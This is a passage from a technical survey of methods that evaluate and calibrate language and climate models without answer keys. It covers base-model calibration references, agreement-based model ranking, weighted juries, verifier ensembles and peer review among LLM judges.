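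*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) includes perfect-model experiments, in which machine-learning models must predict an existing simulator's future climate after training only on its historical data. The benchmark also scores models against evidence about the climates of 127,000, 21,000 and 6,000 years ago, and against observations made after 2015. The historical simulations in CMIP6 end in 2014, so developers could not tune the CMIP6 simulators to the later record.

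Watson-Parris and colleagues compared CMIP6 simulators with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that arrives from the Sun and the energy that leaves. Every simulator underestimated the increase over 2015–2024 by about half. A perfect-model test, which treats one simulator's output as the truth, would have missed this error because that simulator would have shared it.

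ClimateBench also uses a leave-one-out rule, measuring each simulator against the median score of the others so that no simulator contributes to its own benchmark. Watson-Parris and colleagues decided against pooling every simulator's runs into a single forecast. The range of a pooled forecast is too wide because it reflects disagreement among simulators as well as natural variability, so almost any submission centred on the observations would beat it.

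A perfect-model experiment can also show whether a model matches the "truth" for the right reasons, because the tester knows how that truth was made. Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, ran a model of a single atmospheric column with known settings and used its output as artificial observations. They then tried to recover those settings by varying 31 parameters that control clouds, convection and airborne particles. The best-fitting settings greatly reduced the mismatch with the artificial observations but were not the true ones. A Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible settings instead of a single best fit, recovered some of the true settings more consistently. Different settings can fit the same observations and still lead to different projections, so a model that closely matches present conditions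 may not match future ones.

### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

The tests above treat the reference's output as the truth. *Calibration without Ground Truth* makes the weaker assumption that the reference's probabilities are calibrated, even if its answers are often wrong. The method uses these probabilities to correct a stronger model's confidence.

Suitable pairs are common among language models. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version usually gets more answers right but is often overconfident, while the base version tends to be better calibrated.

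The main theorem shows that the weaker model is guaranteed to offer a way to improve the stronger one exactly when their probabilities contradict each other, meaning that no pattern of true outcomes could make both models calibrated. In the paper's example, the models predict whether an investment will double in value. The stronger model gives a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, which implies that 40% of investments double. The weaker model, which is assumed to be calibrated, gives 50% every time. These rates differ, so the stronger model must be miscalibrated.

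The correction has two steps:

1. Find every set of probabilities that is compatible with the reference. In the example, these are all the pairs of probabilities for groups A and B that average 50%.
2. Choose the compatible set closest to the stronger model's own probabilities. This step is called a projection.

If closeness is measured by squared distance, which corresponds to the Brier score, the projection raises both probabilities by ten points, to 20% and 80%. This lowers the average Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%. The correction can still make one group's prediction worse. For example, if the true rates are 10% and 90%, the stronger model was already right about group A, and its prediction there becomes too high. The average still improves because group B gains more than group A loses.

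The guarantee depends on the reference being calibrated. If investments actually double 45% of the time, the same correction leaves the average Brier score unchanged, and if they double 40% of the time, the score gets worse by 0.01. *Calibration without Ground Truth* proves more generally that the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows.

The method also misses errors that do not contradict the reference. If the reference had given 40% every time, the correction would have left the stronger model's 10% and 70% unchanged, even if the true rates were 30% and 50%.

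The experiments used three families of small open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters each: Qwen3, LLaMA 3.1 and Ministral 3. In each family, the base model served as the reference for the instruction-tuned one. The method learned its correction from multiple-choice questions without using their answers, then applied it to new questions. The table compares the result with three alternatives:

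- **Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every confidence level by one constant, which it chooses with an answer key. If the constant is 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%.
- **DACA** (Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment) chooses the constant without an answer key, by matching the base model's confidence on questions where both models give the same answer.
- **Averaging** takes the mean of the two models' confidence levels, which requires running the base model on every new question.

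The figures are expected calibration errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Test and model | Before correction | Projection | DACA | Averaging | Temperature scaling (uses answer key) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| MMLU-Redux, LLaMA 3.1 | 25.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral 3 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 13.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
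| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA 3.1 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral 3 | 16.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 2.3 | 11.1 |
| MMLU, Qwen3 | 14.9 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| MMLU, LLaMA 3.1 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 3.9 |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 | 20.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The projection reduced calibration error by at least 45% in all nine cases and left accuracy almost unchanged. However, DACA had a lower calibration error than the projection in five cases, including all three with LLaMA, and a lower Brier score in seven. Averaging also had a lower calibration error than the projection in seven cases, although one was nearly a tie. The theorem guarantees an improvement on the uncorrected model, but a method without that guarantee can still do better in practice.

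LLaMA's results show that a reference model needs more than good calibration. Its base model had a calibration error of only 2.1 points on MMLU-Redux, but the corrected model's error was still 13.4 points. *Calibration without Ground Truth* attributes this to the base model having low confidence unusually often, which gave the method less information.

A test with a deliberately useless reference supported the same point. The reference gave every option equal probability. It was calibrated because the options were in random order, but it gave no information about which option was correct. With this reference, Qwen3's error on MMLU-Redux fell only from 12.7 to 11.5 points.

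A tester can check the main assumption, that the base model is better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one, with a small set of labelled questions. Fewer than 200 were enough on average in eight of the nine cases, but Ministral 3 on CommonsenseQA needed 750. The tester uses these labels only to choose the reference, not to make the correction. The method is harder to extend to open-ended answers because the calculation grows with the number of possible answers and confidence levels.

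### Scoring algorithms against the vote of the others

A consensus reference can help determine how much to trust each source of evidence. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in causal discovery, the task of working out from data which variables influence which others. Three statistical algorithms analyse the data, and an LLM makes its own judgements from what the variables mean. The procedure, which the paper calls "trust calibration", aims to estimate each source's accuracy rather than compare confidence with accuracy.

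For each pair of variables, the method scores every algorithm against the majority vote of the others, ignoring ties. With three algorithms, this mostly means using the pairs on which the other two agree. The method scores whether a link exists separately from which way it runs. To score the LLM, it samples 30 pairs on which all the algorithms agree and treats their answer as correct.

The method then weights each source's vote by the cube of how far its estimated accuracy exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. Cubing magnifies any error in the pseudo-labels. If the LLM's estimated accuracy is 90% and the algorithms' is 70%, the LLM gets 89% of the weight (0.4³ against 0.2³), but if the algorithms were really right 80% of the time, it should have had only 70%.

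On Win95pts, a benchmark network with 76 variables, all the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs, and these pseudo-labels were 99.6% accurate. But most pairs in such a network have no link, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The method also needs its accuracy estimates for the other 3.4% of pairs, where the algorithms disagree.

Peng and colleagues assume that the LLM has equal knowledge of the disputed and unanimous pairs because both come from the same subject area. The method adjusts for the share of disputed pairs that probably have a link, but not for their difficulty. If pairs that are easy for the algorithms are also easy for the LLM, its estimated accuracy will be too high.

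The full system still worked well. Its Win95pts network had 28 errors when checked against the true network, using a standard count of missing, extra and reversed links, compared with 69 for the next-best LLM-based method. That result depends on every part of the system, so it is only indirect evidence for the leave-one-out estimates.

### Holding out answers from the same model

Some methods hold out extra answers from one model instead of holding out a different model. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, Sem-ECE. It asks a model the same open-ended question many times, and an LLM judge groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then finds the most common answer in one batch and uses that answer's frequency in a separate batch as the model's confidence.

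Using a separate batch avoids overestimating how often a model gives its most common answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In a batch of ten, the more common answer will make up about 62% on average, because chance favours one or the other. In a fresh batch, the same answer will make up 50% on average. The two estimates are close on questions where one answer clearly dominates, so a large gap suggests a difficult question.

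The experiments covered three benchmarks and five commercial model families: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. In most combinations of model and benchmark, confidence from the separate batch was better calibrated than the confidence the model stated in words.

The held-out answers in Sem-ECE measure self-consistency, not correctness. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Its measured confidence would then be 100%, and more samples would not reveal the mistake. Sem-ECE therefore still uses an answer key to decide whether the most common answer is correct.

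Without a held-out model's answers as a key, a tester could only compare the model being tested with itself, using a reference that has all the same systematic errors. A held-out model could expose a mistake that the tested model makes consistently, provided it does not make the same mistake.

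## Experiments on questions whose answers were withheld

Researchers test whether agreement between models can replace an answer key by hiding the key to a benchmark that has one. They rank or weight the models using only the models' answers, then check the results against the key. Depending on the purpose, they correlate the estimated ranking with the true one, measure how much accuracy they would lose by using the model the method selects, or count how often the method picks the right answer.

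### Ranking models by agreement

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Validation Labels Do You Need?*, ran an early version of this experiment on text classifiers, which sort reviews or news stories into categories. A committee of classifiers gave each text a pseudo-label, either by voting or by averaging probabilities, and the method ranked every classifier by how well it matched these pseudo-labels. To limit the number of true labels needed, the method obtains them for the texts with the most uncertain pseudo-labels, drops very weak classifiers from the committee, and repeats.

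Hu and colleagues compared the test accuracy of the classifier that the method chose with that of the one that would have been chosen using a full answer key. With a voting committee and no true labels, the gap ranged from 0.5 points on spam messages to 22.3 points on Yelp reviews. The Yelp classifiers were trained on labels produced by rough rules, so many of them may have repeated those rules' mistakes. The gap was still about 13 points with true labels for 20% of the reviews, but fell to 0.2 with labels for half of them. A set of news stories was easier, and 387 true labels out of 2,000 were enough to find the best classifier.

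*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models without using true labels. The method takes three models at a time. It uses each model's answers as the reference for comparing the other two, ranks the one with closer answers higher, and drops a model that ranks lower in both of its comparisons. The intuition is that an expert and a knowledgeable amateur can both spot a novice.

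When only identical answers count as a match, the triplet rule finds the pair of models that agree most often and drops the third. Shared errors can therefore make the rule fail, as they do the algebra for three models. In the earlier example with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the two weaker models shared errors and agreed on 80% of questions, while the best model agreed with them on only 74% and 66%, so the rule would drop the best model.

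Dhurandhar and colleagues built two ranking algorithms on this rule. The greedy one works as follows:

1. Start with any three models and drop the loser.
2. Add the next model, drop the loser again, and continue until every model has taken part. The two survivors are the top two.
3. Set those two aside and repeat with the remaining models to find the next two, and so on.

Ranking two models requires a third model as judge, so the greedy algorithm picks the overall winner at random from the first two survivors. It then uses that winner as the judge to rank each later pair.

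The full algorithm uses every triplet of models. Each model starts with a reputation of 1. For each pair of models, all the others vote on which is better, with votes weighted by reputation. A model's new reputation is the share of the other models that it beats. The algorithm repeats the voting until the reputations stabilize, then sorts the models by reputation. The number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of models, while in the greedy version it grows with the square.

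### When the triplet rule must work

Dhurandhar and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees the right model drops out. Let the three accuracies be aᵢ > aⱼ > aₖ, and let m be the largest share of questions on which any two models give the same wrong answer. Both better models will vote against the worst one if

aₖ < aᵢ + aⱼ − 1 − m.

The proof starts from the fact that the two better models must both be right on at least aᵢ + aⱼ − 1 of the questions, because their mistakes can't cover more than the sum of their error rates. The worst model can agree with either of them on at most aₖ + m, when they share all its right answers and as many wrong ones as possible. If aₖ + m is less than aᵢ + aⱼ − 1, the better two always agree with each other more than with the worst.

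The condition is demanding. Rearranged, it requires the worst model to trail the middle one by more than the best model's error rate plus m. If the best model is wrong on 10% of questions, the gap must exceed 10 points even if no two models ever share a wrong answer.

If every triplet in a pool meets the condition, the greedy algorithm ranks all the models correctly except the top two, which it has an even chance of putting in the right order. Few pools can meet this requirement. If the best two models score 95% and 90%, the third must score below 85%, the fourth below 75%, the fifth below 60% and the sixth below 35%, and a seventh would have to score below zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can still succeed on larger pools, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

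### Tests on summaries and simulated answers

The main test used stored news article summaries written by 40 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, BLOOM and GPT-J. In each trial, Dhurandhar and colleagues ranked 5 to 15 of the models. They measured how similar two summaries were with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences (bigrams) that two texts share. As a baseline, they scored each model against a "most common answer" made of the 256 most frequent bigrams across all the models' summaries.

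The table gives the results with 3,000 prompts. Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings, with more weight on the top places, and equals 1 when they are identical. The top-five score measures how well a method recovers the true top five.

| Dataset and measure | Full triplets | Greedy triplets | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, rank-biased overlap | 0.889 | 0.885 | 0.805 |
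| CNN/Daily Mail, top five | 0.782 | 0.746 | 0.460 |
| XSUM, rank-biased overlap | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.788 |
| XSUM, top five | 0.761 | 0.731 | 0.371 |

With the setting used in this test, the usual form of the overlap measure gives a random ordering of ten models about 0.80 on average and a complete reversal about 0.72, because any two rankings of the same ten models contain the same names by tenth place. The baseline's overlap of 0.80 was therefore probably no better than chance, and the triplet methods closed less than half of the gap between chance and a perfect ranking. In a smaller test with ten models and 50 prompts, the LLM judge Prometheus-2 scored 0.806, the full algorithm 0.835 and the greedy one 0.841, all close to chance.

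The true ranking also came from ROUGE-2, but with each summary scored against a reference summary. The test therefore showed that summaries from models that resemble the others in their output also tend to resemble the reference, but not that they are better summaries. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE is an imperfect measure.

The methods worked best when the models differed widely in quality. When the researchers chose models of similar quality, all the methods did worse, and the triplet methods no longer beat the baseline.

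A second test simulated multiple-choice answers from models of known accuracy, with between 2 and 50 options per question. With two options, every method ranked the models very poorly because all wrong answers to a yes/no question are identical, so weak models' shared mistakes counted as agreement. With more options, the most common answer was usually right and worked well as a reference, and the full triplet algorithm did about equally well. A simple vote is easier for discrete answers like these. The triplet method is more useful for long texts, which a tester cannot easily merge into one consensus answer.

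### Learning how much to trust each model

A tester can also use agreement between models to decide how much weight to give each model's answer, rather than to rank the models. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues tested this in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) with nine small open-weight models (at most 3 billion parameters) from the Qwen, OLMo, Granite and EuroLLM families. The models' accuracies ranged from 24.4% to 75.0%. Of the benchmark's 1,560 questions, 1,440 were multiple-choice with four options and 120 were arithmetic word problems from GSM8K.

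The method is a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model. It gives each model a single reliability π, the probability that it gives the right answer, and assumes that its wrong answers spread evenly over the m other candidates. Expectation-maximization estimates the reliabilities from unlabelled answers, and each model's vote then gets the weight

log(πm / (1 − π)).

With four options, a model with a reliability of 75% gets a weight of 2.2, one with 50% gets 1.1, and one with 25% gets zero, because random guessing is right 25% of the time. Below 25% the weight is negative, so the model's choice of an answer counts against that answer.

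Each model answered every question eight times, and the method divided that model's vote in proportion to how often it gave each answer. Rozza and colleagues learned the weights on half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half, averaging over ten random splits.

| Method | Answer key used for weights or selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
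| Equal weights, eight answers per model | No | 71.4% |
| Learned weights, one answer per model | No | 72.3% |
| Weights from the key, one answer per model | Yes | 73.0% |
| Best single model | Yes | 75.0% |
| Weights from the key, eight answers per model | Yes | 76.2% |
| Learned weights, eight answers per model | No | 76.9% |

The majority vote was 12 points less accurate than the best single model. Using learned weights with eight answers per model raised accuracy to about two points above the best model's, but with only one answer per model it remained below.

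Weights learned without the answer key did as well as weights taken from it. They scored about 0.6 points higher, but the 95% interval, including variation from refitting both methods, runs from −0.6 to +2.0, so there may be no real difference, or a small advantage from using the key.

Most of the gain over the best single model came from the 120 arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 79.8%. Weighting the answers equally already gave 78.3%, so the improvement came mainly from pooling them. On multiple-choice questions, the weights mattered much more, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 76.6%, but the result only matched the best single model.

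### Right order, wrong numbers

In the same experiment, Rozza and colleagues also ran two earlier methods that estimate each model's accuracy without an answer key. On the multiple-choice questions, both produced rankings with a correlation of 0.97 to the true one, roughly what results from swapping two pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of nine. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, by an average of 14 points for one method and 10 for the other.

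Shared errors probably explain the inflated estimates. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42–44% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors had been independent. The extra agreement raised all nine estimates but did not change their order much. The order is easier to preserve when models differ in accuracy as widely as these did.

The method was also badly overconfident in its combined answers. Its average confidence was 0.991, but only 76.9% of the answers were right, for an expected calibration error of 0.223. This is partly because it counts a model's eight answers as eight independent pieces of evidence. Counting them as one piece lowered the average confidence to 0.917 and the calibration error to 0.155. The method also treats the nine models as independent, although models that share errors provide less information than the same number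 of independent models. A tester would therefore need to recalibrate the confidence figures before using them to decide which pseudo-labels are safe to use.

Questions with more than two options avoid the problem of reversed answers that affects yes/no questions. On a four-option question, a model that is right 10% of the time spreads its other answers over three wrong options, so its answers can't be mistaken for those of a model that is right 90% of the time. Rozza and colleagues proved that the answers determine every model's reliability if there are at least three options, the models' errors are independent, and at least three models differ from chance. This holds even if all the models are worse than guessing.

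The fitting procedure could still fail badly in practice. With one answer per model, each of the ten splits had a solution that fit the unlabelled answers better than the reported one but picked the right answer only about 9% of the time. A tester who chose the solution with the best fit would therefore have chosen the inaccurate one. Expectation-maximization reached this solution when it started from reliabilities of 30%, but not when it started from 60%.

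The method could also fail on small pools of models. When it counted each model's eight answers as one piece of evidence, it collapsed in 58 of the 84 possible pools of three models, with an average accuracy of 15.8%. Counting them as eight pieces prevented the collapse in every pool, though it also made the method more overconfident. Low agreement with the most common answer was a warning sign that could be checked without the answer key. In one split, the collapsed fits agreed with that answer on only 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the other fits.

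### Choosing among many responses

Panels of judges pose the same weighting problem. A common way to get better answers from a model is to sample many responses to each question and have other models, called verifiers, score them. Verifiers can be LLM judges or reward models, which are trained to score answers. The system returns the response with the best combined score, and researchers check it against the hidden answer key.

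In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) found that the success rates of individual verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points, so a plain average gives bad ones too much influence. Weights fitted with the full answer key beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but weights fitted with answers to only 1% of the questions did far worse. Their method, Weaver, estimates the verifiers' accuracy mainly from their agreement with one another and uses a small labelled set for quantities such as the overall share of correct responses.

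Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, removed the labelled set. Their method, Fully Unsupervised Score Ensembling, builds on the spectral method of Jaffe and colleagues, which assumes that any three verifiers err independently given the truth. It tries to make the scores fit that assumption better before using it:

1. Turn each verifier's scores into yes/no verdicts by choosing a cut-off. If three verifiers err independently, their three-way covariance divided by the covariance of the first two depends only on the third. FUSE looks for cut-offs that keep this ratio as constant as possible across different pairs.
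2. Use the spectral method to estimate how often each verifier accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones. Drop any verifier that seems worse than chance.
3. For every group of three verifiers, calculate the probability that each response is correct, and average these probabilities into pseudo-labels.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the pseudo-labels from the original scores, and return the response it rates highest.

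If the ratio varies, the verifiers' errors must be dependent. A constant ratio can occur either when the errors are independent or when all the verifiers share errors to the same degree.

Lee and colleagues first tested FUSE on five standard benchmarks, with 100 responses per question from Llama models of two sizes and up to 33 open-source verifiers. FUSE beat both the majority vote and the plain average of verifier scores in all ten combinations of benchmark and model. It also beat Weaver in five of the ten, although Weaver used the correct answers to 5% of the questions.

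They then ran two harder tests. One used 50 responses by Gemini 3 Pro Preview to each of 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The other used 50 responses by Qwen3-30B to each of 123 altered problems from the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and nine open-weight verifiers. The table shows how often each method chose a correct response in these two tests and on one of the standard benchmarks.

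| Method | GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B | Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | IMO Shortlist, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 42.3% | 52.1% | 53.3% |
| Majority vote | 49.5% | not reported | 57.7% |
| Plain average of verifiers | 57.6% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Best verifier, chosen with the key | 50.8% | 53.5% | 59.7% |
| Weaver, with 5% of answers | 64.1% | 51.2% | 62.1% |
| FUSE | 64.4% | 54.3% | 63.8% |

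FUSE beat a random choice by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only about 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, or about 14 of the 649 questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it beat the best single verifier by about five questions, and the plain average of the verifiers did slightly worse than picking a response at random. So FUSE still came first on the questions that most resemble ones with no answer key, but combining the verifiers helped little there.

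On the IMO problems, FUSE tied with the plain average. The nine verifiers were about equally accurate and their errors were nearly independent, so equal weights were close to the best possible.

Older methods did much worse on the standard benchmarks. The original spectral method did worse than the plain average in seven of the ten combinations, and Dawid and Skene's method did worse in all ten. Yet a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's model did well in the experiment by Rozza and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the pool of 33 verifiers, which included several scores derived from the same reward model, such as its average, minimum and maximum rating of the steps in a response. Such scores are almost certain to break the independence assumption.

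### From benchmarks to questions without answers

All these experiments needed an answer key to show that a method works without one. Their results apply to questions without an answer key only if the questions, the answers and the pool of models are similar enough to those in the experiments.

The selection of questions can affect the results. Lee and colleagues kept only the questions from Humanity's Last Exam for which at least one of the 50 responses was correct, since no selection method can succeed on the others. This makes the comparison of methods clearer, but a tester without an answer key can't apply the filter. They would also have to choose a response to every question the model cannot answer, and some verifiers would probably give one of the wrong responses a high score.

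Public benchmarks may also make agreement look more informative than it is. Models that have seen a question and its answer in training will agree on the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to new questions. The IMO test reduced this risk because experts had altered the problems to prevent memorization.

When a question has many possible answers, two models are unlikely to make the same mistake by coincidence, so their agreement is stronger evidence that both are right. Agreement is therefore more informative on numerical problems like those in GSM8K, where the nine small models proposed an average of 18 different answers per problem, than on yes/no questions. Essays and proofs can vary even more, but the tester then needs a way to decide whether two of them agree. A measure such as ROUGE can rate two summaries as similar because of their wording, even if one contains a factual error.

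A wide spread of abilities also helps. The nine models in the jury experiment ranged from chance-level to 75% accuracy, which made them easy to rank and left room for learned weights to improve on a plain average. The strongest models of late 2026 are likely to be nearly equal in ability. For a tester comparing them, the IMO result suggests that learned weights will add little to a plain average, and the summarization tests suggest that the ranking will be less reliable.

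One alternative is to fit weights on a benchmark that has an answer key, then use them on questions without one. Lee and colleagues tried this on a mixture of five benchmarks. With the smaller Llama model, Weaver chose a correct response 60.1% of the time when its labelled questions came from all five benchmarks and 58.4% when they came only from GPQA. The plain average and FUSE, which use no labels, scored 64.2% and 65.2%.

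Near-equal models at the top are the hardest to rank, and often the ones the tester cares about most. Suppose two models are right on 90% and 89% of yes/no questions, and the reference is a third model that is right on 90%. If all errors are independent, the better model's rate of agreement with the reference is only 0.8 percentage points higher. It would take about 12,000 questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Even with an answer key, it would take about 7,500.

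The larger problem is that adding questions reduces only random error. If the weaker model repeats the reference's mistakes on 0.4% more of the questions than chance predicts, the better model's measured advantage disappears. If the overlap is any greater, adding questions makes the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

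## Experiments on open-ended tasks, checked against human preferences

Exact matching doesn't work for advice, summaries and essays, so testers need another way to compare two texts. They also need another standard for checking the resulting ranking of models, and they usually use human preferences. On the public website Chatbot Arena, for example, users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

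### Comparing free-text answers

Word overlap, such as ROUGE-2's count of shared two-word sequences, takes the least computation of any comparison, but it can mislead badly. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" has five such sequences, and "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" contains four of them, although the sentences contradict each other. "Expectant mothers can take it" agrees with the first sentence but shares none. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, used LLM judges instead, noting that earlier researchers had found ROUGE unfair to long answers.

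A second approach compares meaning. A model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. This handles paraphrases better, but two long answers that differ in one crucial fact can still get similar lists.

An LLM judge can look for the crucial fact, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge can reach different verdicts under different prompts. Judges of similar size tended to agree with each other, but larger judges tended to agree better with exact solutions. Agreement between two small judges may therefore reflect shared mistakes.

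The order of the answers can also affect the judge's verdict. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, used GPT-4o to compare each pair of answers in both orders. They discarded 58.3% of the comparisons on one set of prompts and 50.7% on another because the two verdicts conflicted.

Some judges are very consistent but not necessarily right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B had exact repeat rates of 97.3% and 92.3%.

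### Peer review among models

In peer review, the models being ranked also act as the judges. Li and colleagues' version, called peer rank, works as follows:

1. Every model answers every question.
2. Every model reviews each pair of answers without seeing who wrote them, once in each order, and picks a winner or declares a tie.
3. Each contestant's score is the weighted average of the win rates that the reviewers give it. At first, all reviewers have equal weight.
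4. The algorithm rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides them by their total. These become the reviewers' weights for the next round.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the numbers settle.

Li and colleagues tested five models on 80 open-ended questions. The table shows each model's Elo rating, a score from chess that rises with each win, and rises more when the opponent is strong.

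| Model | GPT-4 as only judge | Peers, equal weights | Peers, learned weights | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1282 | 1165 | 1213 | 1236 |
| Claude 1 | 1150 | 1104 | 1125 | 1127 |
| Vicuna-13B | 883 | 930 | 912 | 920 |
| GPT-3.5 | 890 | 919 | 894 | 868 |
| PaLM 2 | 804 | 881 | 856 | 847 |

The learned weights reduced the average error from 38 points to 14, but equal weights already ranked the models in the same order as the human raters did. On single comparisons, the weighted peers matched the human majority 67.3% of the time, against 64.3% for GPT-4 alone. Comparisons between the closely matched GPT-3.5 and Vicuna were much harder. With three possible verdicts, the weighted peers agreed with people on 46.3% of these comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed with people on 35.0%.

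The updating can also amplify a taste that several reviewers share. Suppose reviewer A gives models A, B and C win rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, and human raters agree. Reviewers B and C both prefer a different style and give win rates of 25%, 75% and 50%. The algorithm then runs as follows:

| Round | Reviewer weights (A, B, C) | Contestant scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 43%, 67%, 40% |
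| 2 | 11%, 89%, 0% | 31%, 72%, 47% |
| 3 | 0%, 73%, 27% | 25%, 75%, 50% |
| 4 | 0%, 67%, 33% | 25%, 75%, 50% |

Model A starts second and ends last, and the only reviewer that agreed with people loses all its weight.

*PiCO* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2024) treats peer review as an optimization problem. Five randomly chosen models review each pair of answers, and a model's score is the total weight of the votes for it. PiCO looks for the reviewer weights that correlate most strongly with the scores. It then removes the lowest-scoring reviewer and repeats the search until it has removed 60% of the models from the reviewing pool.

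The test used 15 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B. These models form 105 pairs, and a random ranking would put about 52 of them in the opposite order from human preferences. On Chatbot Arena, PiCO reversed 12 pairs, compared with 24 when every reviewer's vote counted equally. On two other datasets, it reversed an average of 14.5 and 17 pairs, compared with 22 on both when votes counted equally.

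*UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) extended peer review to models that read images. The reviewer writes its own question about an image, and two other models answer it. The reviewer then judges which answer is more correct and how well each model understood the image. A separate model, CLIP, scores how well each answer matches the image. The method adjusts the reviewers' weights to bring them closer to the models' scores.

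The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 11B. The main test compared UPME's results with the models' scores on two benchmarks with human-written questions and answers, rather than with human preferences. The correlation was 0.944 on MMStar and 0.814 on ScienceQA, against 0.725 and 0.463 for ordinary peer review. With only six models, these correlations are imprecise. In a separate check of individual verdicts, UPME agreed with humans 95.9% and 87.4% of the time, against 71.1% and 68.2% for ordinary peer review.

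Part of the gain may come from letting reviewers write the questions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 Haiku misjudged two answers to a benchmark question that it could not answer itself, but judged correctly on a question it had written. But questions that a weak reviewer can answer may be too easy to separate the strongest models.

### Are better answerers better judges?

Peer review assumes that models that answer better also judge better. Ning and colleagues, who state this assumption explicitly, tested it by setting the models' weights by hand, evenly spaced from 1 for the model that people ranked highest to 0 for the lowest. On Chatbot Arena, this reduced the number of reversed pairs only from 24 to 23. PiCO's optimized weights reduced it to 18, and the full method, which also removes weak reviewers, reduced it to 12. Evenly spaced weights based on the true order therefore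 helped little, and most of the improvement came from choosing the weights differently and removing the weakest reviewers.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They ranked 15 models as writers, by how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a baseline model's, and as judges, by how well their verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval, a set of mostly open-ended prompts, and 0.97 on the more technical Arena-Hard. These figures exclude comparisons on which GPT-4o gave contradictory verdicts, and including them made the correlation much lower.

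GPT-4o was the standard for both rankings, so a model whose judgments were similar to GPT-4o's would rank high in both. Human votes provide a more independent check. Liu and colleagues scored 23 models as judges and combined the results with scores from IFEval, a rule-based test of instruction-following. The combined ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, although IFEval contributed to that figure.

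The assumption that better writers are better judges can fail when judging requires factual knowledge. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models rate one another's work, three Claude Opus models were the strongest writers but only middling judges of facts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of facts but an average writer. A method that weights reviewers by their writing would therefore have given Gemini too little influence. On the five subjective criteria, however, better writers also tended to be better judges.

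### Estimating each judge's reliability

A tester can avoid this assumption by estimating how good each judge is from its verdicts. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this by extending the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Each contestant i has a quality score sᵢ, and each judge k has a discrimination parameter γₖ. The probability that judge k prefers model i to model j is

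1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

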